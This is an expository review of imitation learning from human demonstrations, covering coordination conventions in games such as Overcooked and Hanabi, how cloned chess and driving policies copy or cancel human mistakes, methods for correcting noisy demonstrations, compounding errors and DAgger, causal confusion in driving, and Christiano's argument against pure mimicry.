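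People's convention may also be better than the one self-play finds. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version used in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time, which is unlikely early in training. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid version, ordinary self-play never led agents to hunt the stag together, but it often did when a moderate number of recordings from agents that hunted together were added.

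This suggests a way for an agent to learn a convention without also learning people's mistakes. The designer can reduce λ to zero during training, so that the recordings influence which equilibrium the agent reaches, but the agent isn't rewarded for copying mistakes once it is there. However, the partners in these experiments were trained agents that followed their conventions consistently. The method assumes that the group is already playing an equilibrium, but people who make mistakes may not be.

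### Convention or unfamiliarity?

Carroll and colleagues don't make that assumption. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for every onion soup they serve. They recorded pairs of people playing, used the recordings to clone a model of a human player for each of five kitchens, and trained agents to score as highly as possible alongside the clone. The agents learned to work with someone who plays as people do, rather than to imitate people themselves.

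Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agents trained with the human model did better than the two types trained only with artificial partners, and in the other two they did about as well as the better of those types. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people who came the other way until the people moved. The agents trained with the human model could often adapt to either direction.

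The gap was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which a clone can't do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that such clones also don't cover the full range of how people play. Results from tests with cloned partners therefore need to be checked with people.

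Self-play agents might fail in Overcooked simply because a partner does something they haven't seen before, rather than because they follow the wrong convention. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OvercookedV2* by saving situations from games between different agents and using them as starting points for further self-play. The agents saw situations that arise between agents that haven't trained together, but still trained only with themselves. The table shows the average scores of ten agents when paired with themselves and with one another.

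| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled agents' scores with others in two kitchens and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. That seems right for most of the gap, but in the Coordination Ring, where players have to agree on a direction, agents still scored 71 points (more than three soups) less with others than with themselves.

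### Coordinating with people without human data

If unfamiliarity is most of the problem, an agent could prepare for people by practising with a wide range of artificial partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues had already shown that this works in Overcooked, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that the agents would settle on different conventions, and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. Then they trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies.

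In games with 114 people, this agent served more soups on average than agents trained by self-play or with a model trained to imitate people, and people preferred it as a partner. It also used the two cooking pots about equally often, as people do, while the other agents used one much more than the other. So an agent can learn to behave somewhat like people without any data about them.

When the researchers left out the unskilled partners (the early and middle copies), the number of soups served with a cloned human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. An agent needs practice with slips as well as with conventions, because one that has only worked with experts doesn't learn what to do when its partner stands still or puts an onion in the wrong place.

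The comparison was somewhat unfair to the method that used human data, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people per kitchen and used half of this data to clone the training partner, whereas Carroll and colleagues had collected about 16 games per kitchen. The experiment shows that varied artificial partners can be better than a weak model of people, but it does not show how they compare with a good one. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

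More recent work has also varied the kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained by self-play in many kitchens can cooperate with new partners, including people, in new kitchens. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens and tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens. Their own method scored highest, even though four of the others had trained in those two kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that practice with varied, imperfect partners helps, based on games with 40 people.

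Varying the environment doesn't get rid of conventions, though. Zhang and colleagues also used a game similar to the passing game, in which two agents have to go to the same one of two places. Agents trained by self-play with many locations coped well with new ones, but when the partner was new too, they scored only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

Practice with varied partners teaches an agent to watch its partner and go along with what it does, so it helps only if the agent has time to watch. In the passing game, suppose half the training partners keep left and half keep right. If the agent can see which side its partner has chosen, it will always match. If both have to choose at the same moment, it can average no better than 0.5 with a stranger. If they meet ten times, and a mismatch in the first encounter doesn't end the series, the agent can guess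 once and match in the other nine, for an average of 0.95.

Suitable partners are also hard to produce when there are many possible conventions. In one of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, a speaker must name three landmarks using 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes even if each landmark has a single symbol. A few dozen training runs are unlikely to produce the code a particular group uses.

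Hanabi players face this problem on a larger scale. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 100,000 two-player games collected from a website whose players follow elaborate conventions. In the released sample, pairs of people averaged 23.37 points. The researchers built stand-ins for these players by cloning them and then refining the clones through self-play anchored to human play. They paired the stand-ins with agents trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, with agents trained by other methods with and without human data, and with a language model. They concluded that current methods have significant difficulty producing agents compatible with people when each player sees only part of the game.

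Even copying those players wouldn't make an agent a good partner for everyone, because an agent has to copy the convention of the people it will meet. The board game club members in Hu and colleagues' study knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and may never have learned the website's conventions.

### When copying is necessary

Copying a convention is necessary only if a task has several workable but incompatible solutions. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, separately trained agents score almost as well together as alone, because there are few good ways to work there. An agent that learns to do the job well will probably work well with anyone else who does.

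When a task has several solutions, people and agents can still coordinate if one side adapts in time. Some of the people in Carroll and colleagues' study noticed that a self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, and kept out of its way. Strouse and colleagues' agent adapts to its partner instead. Either is possible in a game where a collision delays the players by a second or two and they can try again, but two cars approaching each other at full speed have no chance to retry.

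The third condition is that the parties have no way to agree on a solution as they go. No-press Diplomacy forbids messages, and Hanabi limits hints so strictly that players need conventions to interpret them. By contrast, the robots in Goyal and colleagues' hallway could signal a side early, so they didn't have to keep to the usual side.

On a fast country road, all three conditions hold for the choice of which side to drive on, so a self-driving car has to use the same side as the people who drive there. The conditions hold only partly for the order in which cars leave a four-way stop. Drivers move slowly there and can edge forward or wave each other through, so a car with unfamiliar habits will more often cause a delay than a crash.

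## Which human mistakes does an imitator copy, and which cancel out?

A car that learns to drive from recordings of people also learns from their mistakes. Whether it repeats them depends partly on how it turns the probabilities it has learned into actions. The simplest way is to sample, or draw an action at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that at an awkward junction 30% of drivers misjudge the gap and pull out too early. A perfect clone that samples will do the same 30% of the time, while a clone that always takes the most probable action will never do so, because most drivers waited.

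### What a majority vote removes

Taking the most probable action works like a vote among the demonstrators. Suppose 11 people choose between two actions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are. Adding up the cases from k = 6 to k = 11 gives

Σ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 92%,

and the figure gets closer to 100% as more people vote. But this depends on independence. If all 11 go wrong on the same occasions, perhaps because a hedge hides the same cars from all of them, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If the junction is so deceptive that each person is right only 30% of the time, independent voters reach the right answer about 8% of the time, much less often than any one of them would alone.

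Now suppose 99.5% of drivers roll through an empty stop sign. A clone that samples will stop fully about once in 200 arrivals, while one that takes the most probable action will roll through every time, as it would if only 85% of drivers did. Taking the most probable action therefore removes slips, but it makes the clone always repeat the biases and customary violations that most drivers share, such as coming off the motorway too fast if most drivers do.

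Designers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the program almost always choose the most probable action. The table shows the effect on two choices with two options each.

| Temperature | Waiting for a safe gap, as 70% of drivers do | Stopping fully, as 15% of drivers do |
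|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.1% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The setting that gets rid of the misjudged gap also gets rid of the lawful stop.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define transcendence as a model outperforming every expert it learned from. They first prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't achieve this if all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally. With unlimited data, the model's probabilities are the average of the experts', so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

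They then prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always taking the most probable action does. This can happen with a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or with a group of experts who are each right about one kind of situation and pick at random in the others. In both cases, the random mistakes are spread across the possible actions, so the right action is the most probable one.

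To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The training data included the written moves and the results, but not the board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The researchers rated the networks by having them play Stockfish, a leading chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third didn't surpass the players it had learned from.

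Much of the gain came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the first network, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places. Even at the low temperature, the network chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23% at a temperature of 1. So it kept many weaknesses, some of which the players it imitated presumably shared.

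Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network didn't improve because its data was less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves did vary less in the set with the 1500 limit than in the other two. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This is hard to confirm with only three networks, and variety in moves is a rough guide to whether mistakes are independent. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

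In the same study, lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that some methods find even more probable answers than ordinary low-temperature sampling does, but that those answers are not always more correct.

### When some people know better

A vote can't correct a misconception that most people share. An imitator may still avoid it if most of the recordings about a subject come from people who know that subject. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection.

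For example, suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 20% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 55% of the time. If both write equally often about both subjects, an imitator that samples is right 55% of the time too. But if each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, the imitator is right

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

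of the time, without any vote. The proof about sampling doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that all experts face the same situations.

Abreu and colleagues tested both routes by training a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes. The model got more than 80% of the questions right when it always chose the most probable answer. The correct answer could be the most probable even with so little support because the experts' wrong answers were all different. In another experiment, specialised experts each knew 10% or even 1% of the facts. The model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own fields.

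It was harder to get a model to combine two facts that no single expert knew together. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It answered more than 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Skill selection could help at a blind junction where local drivers know to stop, if they make up most of the recorded traffic, but it can't help with a bad habit that nearly all drivers have everywhere.

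### Copying blunders on purpose

Sometimes a designer wants an imitator to copy human mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine chess networks that predict which move a person will play. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. A program that can predict where players of a given strength are likely to go wrong could warn them about difficult positions, help a teacher choose exercises, or serve as a more instructive opponent.

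The weak computer opponents already on chess sites didn't play like weak humans. Sites usually weaken the Stockfish engine by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that these weakened versions matched people's moves between 33% and 41% of the time, and that stronger versions were generally better even at predicting weak players. The best network trained by self-play reached 46%. The Maia networks reached between 46% and 53%, and each did best on players close to its own rating band. They predicted people's moves better when they didn't search ahead.

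*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3, the newest version of Maia, matches 57.1% of human moves on a common test set, compared with 51.6% for the original. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human chess moves and describes a network that predicts human moves in Go.

Maia picks the most probable move, much like taking the most popular choice in a vote, so it should miss most slips. It predicted blunders better than the self-play networks in almost every comparison, but it predicted good moves more accurately than blunders. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced a single network for all skill levels, attributes this to bad moves being more random. The blunders such a network predicts correctly are therefore likely to be ones that many players of that strength would make in that position, and a teacher would probably want to start with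 those.

A network can copy a blunder and still encode the information needed to avoid it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which the chess network Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player but finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting.

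Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest skill settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. A copied blunder therefore doesn't show the limit of what the network can do. However, Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so a network trained only on weak players might not have this hidden ability.

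### Correcting the recordings

Most designers want fewer mistakes, and some try to correct the recordings or give the bad parts less weight. Unless someone labels every mistake, they have to assume something about what mistakes look like.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all demonstrators are trying to show the same thing, and that each recorded action is the intended action plus some error. Their method lets the network replace a recorded action with any action within a distance Δ of it, and favours replacements that make the demonstrations more consistent. If someone teaching a robot to play air hockey hits the puck off-centre, the network can treat the shot as a failed attempt at a straight one. In tests that included demonstrations from 20 people, the robots generally learned better policies this way than with existing methods. A larger Δ produces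 a simpler policy, but it may be further from what people showed.

This works when errors are scattered around a shared intention. But suppose most drivers roll through a stop sign at 8 km/h. If Δ is 3 km/h, the network can't turn a roll into a full stop. If Δ is 10 km/h, it can, but it can make the recordings just as consistent by turning the full stops into rolls.

In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) flag the more unusual half of the data as noisy and repair it with a model trained on the other half. They assume that errors are random and that at least half the data is clean. Given only data on drivers arriving at empty stop signs, a filter like this would be more likely to flag full stops as noisy than rolling ones.

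Other methods rank the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey note that a robot can use a ranking to become better than its best demonstrator, but that asking people to judge demonstrations is slow and subjective. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by inferring each demonstrator's skill and scoring every recorded action automatically. They assume that all demonstrators mix actions from the same good policy and the same bad policy, but in different proportions. A network learns to predict which demonstrator took each action, and the differences between demonstrators reveal two groups of actions. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to earn high scores.

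This method can work even when the right action isn't the most common one. Pan and colleagues tested it with six artificial demonstrators controlling simulated bodies that walked, ran or swam. Even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the good policy, the agent did better than agents trained on the same mixed data with other methods. But the bad actions all came from one half-trained policy, and people's mistakes may be harder to separate from their good actions.

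The method also needs the demonstrators to differ. It might be able to separate full stops from rolling stops if careful drivers stopped fully 60% of the time and others 5%, but not if everyone stopped fully 15% of the time, because there would be no difference between drivers to learn from.

Even when the method separates good actions from bad ones, it can give the bad ones the high scores, because the recordings don't show which group is good. Pan and colleagues therefore have an expert check a few actions and reverse the scores if necessary. They used five checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

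### Why behaviour alone can't identify mistakes

The risk of reversed scores is an example of a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π, so collecting more recordings can't help.

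Any reward function can produce the observed behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The table gives five explanations for why a driver rolls through empty stop signs.

| What the driver wants | How well the driver pursues it |
|---|---|
| To save time when nobody is coming | Sensibly |
| To stop fully every time | Badly, because habit takes over |
| Nothing | The driver would behave the same way whatever the goal |
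| To do exactly what the driver does | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly what the driver does | As badly as possible |

Each row fits everything the driver does, given suitable details. To help this driver, an agent would have to act very differently depending on which row is true.

The last three rows look absurd, but preferring simpler explanations would not exclude them. They are among the simplest by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to compute it, and turning the behaviour into one of the last three rows takes only a little more code. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

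A preference for simplicity can't settle the direction of the goal either. If we reverse both the goal and the way of planning in any realistic pair, the person wants the opposite of the original goal but plans as if they wanted the original. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

The argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a goal take little code. They also only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, on the grounds that views of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time. The problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on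 this conjecture.

Researchers usually get around this problem by making assumptions about how people plan. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose better actions more often and make random errors. This excludes the absurd explanations and works well for slips, but these methods can mistake a shared bias for a preference. If drivers regularly come off the motorway too fast because they misjudge their speed, such a method may infer that they like going fast. Other researchers model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, while inferring people's preferences, but they need to know which biases to look for.

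Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

Asking the driver still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone has to decide how far to trust it. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

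Chess researchers can count blunders because they assume that players want to win, which is nearly always true, although a parent may lose to a child on purpose. Pan and colleagues needed only one answer from an expert because it is clear what a simulated walking robot is supposed to do. But a police officer and a commuter might disagree about whether rolling through a stop sign at an empty intersection is a mistake.

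## What mistakes does imitation add that no human made?

In simulation, cloned driving policies have stopped at a red light and stayed there after it turned green, although the drivers they learned from never did this. Copying itself causes errors like this, so finding better demonstrators won't prevent them. These errors arise when a policy drifts into situations that nobody recorded, when it bases its actions on the wrong part of what it observes, or when it is physically unable to do what people do.

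### How small errors grow

A policy cloned from a human driver learns from the situations that driver got into, but once the policy is driving, its own actions affect what it sees next. If it steers slightly wrong on a bend, it can drift toward the edge of the road. If the driver always stayed in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no example of steering back from the edge, and the policy may well steer wrong again.

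Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert at a given step, averaged over the situations the expert got into. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the clone makes at least one mistake during the run is then at most εT. After that mistake it may be in a situation it has never seen, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from then on, which costs at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

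εT · T = εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the expected cost would be εT, or 0.1.

The bound is a little high, because a mistake halfway through a run can ruin only the second half. But the expected number of mistakes can still grow with the square of T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which each prediction depends on the one before. With the same ε and T, the paper's formula for this example gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

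To avoid this growth, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there.
3. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

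The policy now learns from the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If it differs from the expert with probability ε in those situations, its extra cost over a run of T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove this, Ross and colleagues replace the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the run. Each replacement changes the action at one step and lowers the cost by at most u when the two would have acted differently, which happens with probability ε. The T replacements together therefore lower the expected cost by at most uTε.

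With the numbers above, the bound is 0.1 if the car recovers from a wrong action in one step and 0.5 if it takes five. But if a wrong action sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are easy to recover from.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A policy cloned from a person's steering kept falling off, and adding more demonstration laps didn't help, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of about one lap each, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle, because it had no example of what to do that close to one.

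DAgger needs an expert who can label new situations throughout training. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, point out that both this and repeated practice in a simulator are often too expensive, or even impossible, for safety-critical systems. They add that outside disturbances, or errors in the model engineers used to design the system, can put even a perfect copy of the expert in unfamiliar situations.

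### Is cloning really so bad over long runs?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the usual score, the log-probability of the recorded actions. The older analysis estimates the error at each step and then assumes that every error does as much damage as possible. Foster and colleagues instead bound how much the clone's whole runs differ from the expert's.

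A newer analysis shows that if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number of recordings needed for a given total error grows in proportion to T, not T² as the older analysis implied. A run ten times as long therefore needs ten times as many recordings rather than a hundred times as many. If the total payoff has a fixed range, as when all that matters is whether the car arrives, the number needn't grow at all. The εT² bound still holds for any given ε, but recordings restrict the clone's behaviour more than the older analysis assumed.

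The result requires that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the same network chooses the action at every step. Under these conditions, asking the expert for labels during training, as DAgger does, brings no further improvement in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the clones worse. But the experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a network can probably represent more easily than a person's behaviour.

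People also don't always do the same thing in the same situation, as the drivers at the empty stop sign show. Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² is sometimes unavoidable when experts are inconsistent, although it becomes linear again under a condition similar to mistakes being easy to recover from.

These results apply to tasks in which the clone can match the expert's action exactly, such as choosing a chess move or a word. But a clone choosing a steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if a deviation grows by 5% per step, a car that starts one centimetre off course is about 1.3 metres off after 100 steps.

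An imitator's deviations from the expert can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, and even when the expert acts smoothly and consistently. The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. The expert's way of correcting deviations in each system works there but would make them grow in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match what the expert did. A learner that imitates the expert closely will therefore choose corrections that make one of the systems unstable.

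The theorem covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy with little randomness. It proves that such hard cases exist, but doesn't show that ordinary driving is one of them. In a simulation of a hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning suffered badly from growing errors. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and carrying out four or eight actions in a row before taking a new observation helped further. But over time, all the learned policies did worse than doing nothing.

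Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works well if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over different situations. This is a reason to keep some slips in the recordings, because a driver who drifts toward the kerb and steers back shows the clone how to recover.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A clone can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses as its main example a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard can predict braking from the light. But when the network is driving, the light doesn't come on until the car brakes, so the car never starts braking. A network trained without a view of the dashboard has to learn from pedestrians in front of the car, and it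 drives well.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained policies to imitate an expert on five simulated tasks, including driving a car up a hill, hopping on one leg and playing Pong. Some policies were also given the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. But when they performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never did as well. In Pong, they played worse than the other policies even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

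De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results from Grand Theft Auto V, a video game with realistic streets. The results covered two driving policies, only one of which received its car's recent positions as input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
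| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the policy that predicted the recordings better drove only about half as far.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses a red light to explain why a car's history is so misleading. Suppose a recording contains 300 moments of waiting with the brake on, followed by 100 moments of driving. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the light turns green, so its error rate is about 0.25%, but a car with this policy never drives off.

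Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated movement tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. On the humanoid task, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The clones whose actions were easiest to predict relative to the expert's also tended to perform worst. Some clones of a running robot were very predictable only because they ignored what was happening around them and never started to move.

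### What later driving research found

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the red-light problem in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian and always obeyed the rules, so the clone couldn't have copied the problem from a bad driver. In the recordings, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating and often failed to set off again.

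With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car wouldn't move, and in most conditions 10 hours of recordings gave better results than 100. Most of the extra hours showed the same few simple behaviours. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual signs that a car should be moving. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

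*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a trade-off in which cars that use more throttle get stuck less often but hit other cars more often.

De Haan and colleagues tried to find out which observations cause the expert's actions. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tested it with different subsets hidden, and kept the choice that earned the most reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to identify the right inputs. They had not yet tried the method in realistic driving.

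A simpler solution is to withhold the misleading information. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), many leading imitation methods still use a single camera frame for this reason, but one frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) builds on a driving planner that avoids this problem by keeping the other vehicles' history and leaving out only the car's own. But even the car's current speed can be a shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that common designs let the planner rely on it and bypass much of the scene. Driving researchers also use reinforcement learning to correct such shortcuts.

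Some newer systems write out their reasoning before they act, which might help them identify causes. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this with models that take in video and text. They trained the models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping the same speed. Some of the models also learned to explain first what would have prevented the accident. The researchers then hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background, and checked whether the decision changed.

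People changed their decisions mainly when the cause disappeared. One of the models that explained itself changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause disappeared, 55% when an irrelevant object disappeared and 52% when a piece of background disappeared. Most of the other models were similarly indiscriminate, whether or not they explained themselves. The explanations mostly made the models more cautious. In ordinary videos without an accident, versions of one model trained to explain themselves chose to stop or slow down in 61% to 69% of cases, compared with 12% to 25% for versions without this training. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a car is responding to the right thing, although these were all fairly small open models and larger ones may do better.

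### Copying someone with different abilities

More data and better training can reduce the errors described so far. A different problem remains when the imitator can't do what the person does. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. The copycat's main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't, for example, scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

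Christiano doesn't think it matters much that people are bad at some tasks, such as controlling a robot's joints by hand, since another AI can help them give the demonstrations. A simple example shows the serious difficulty. A person stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over in almost exactly the way the person does.

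The table compares three policies for the robot, treating quick success, slow success and collapse as the possible behaviours.

| Robot's policy | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL(robot ‖ human) | Piles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 5% | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 | 0% |
| Fail half the time, otherwise stack slowly | 2.5% | infinite | 50% |
| Always stack slowly | 0% | infinite | 100% |

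If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), because the person fails 5% of the time. If the robot has any chance of stacking slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. By both measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

Reversing the divergence doesn't help. KL(human ‖ robot) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually stacks quickly, which the robot can never do. If the training program avoids the infinity by giving quick success a tiny, fixed probability, the robot can improve its score only by making the recorded failures more probable, so it will again learn to fail every time.

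If the program ignored time and compared only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot could match the person perfectly by stacking slowly 95% of the time. But the designer would have to know that speed doesn't matter for this task, as it often does in traffic. Christiano sees no easy, principled way to fix the problem in general.

The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose people drive at 50 km/h on a wet street and can see a pedestrian from 60 metres away, while an automated car's cameras recognise one only from 30 metres. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it copies people's speed, it may hit a pedestrian whom any of them would have avoided. To be as safe as they are, it has to drive more slowly. From 40 km/h, for example, it would stop in about 23 metres.

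Only a perfect copy is therefore sure never to do anything its user wouldn't do. An imperfect copy does whatever counts as the closest match under its training method. Each action the failing robot takes is one the person sometimes takes, but no person behaves that way overall. Limiting the robot to what the person does isn't even desirable, since its best option is something the person never does.

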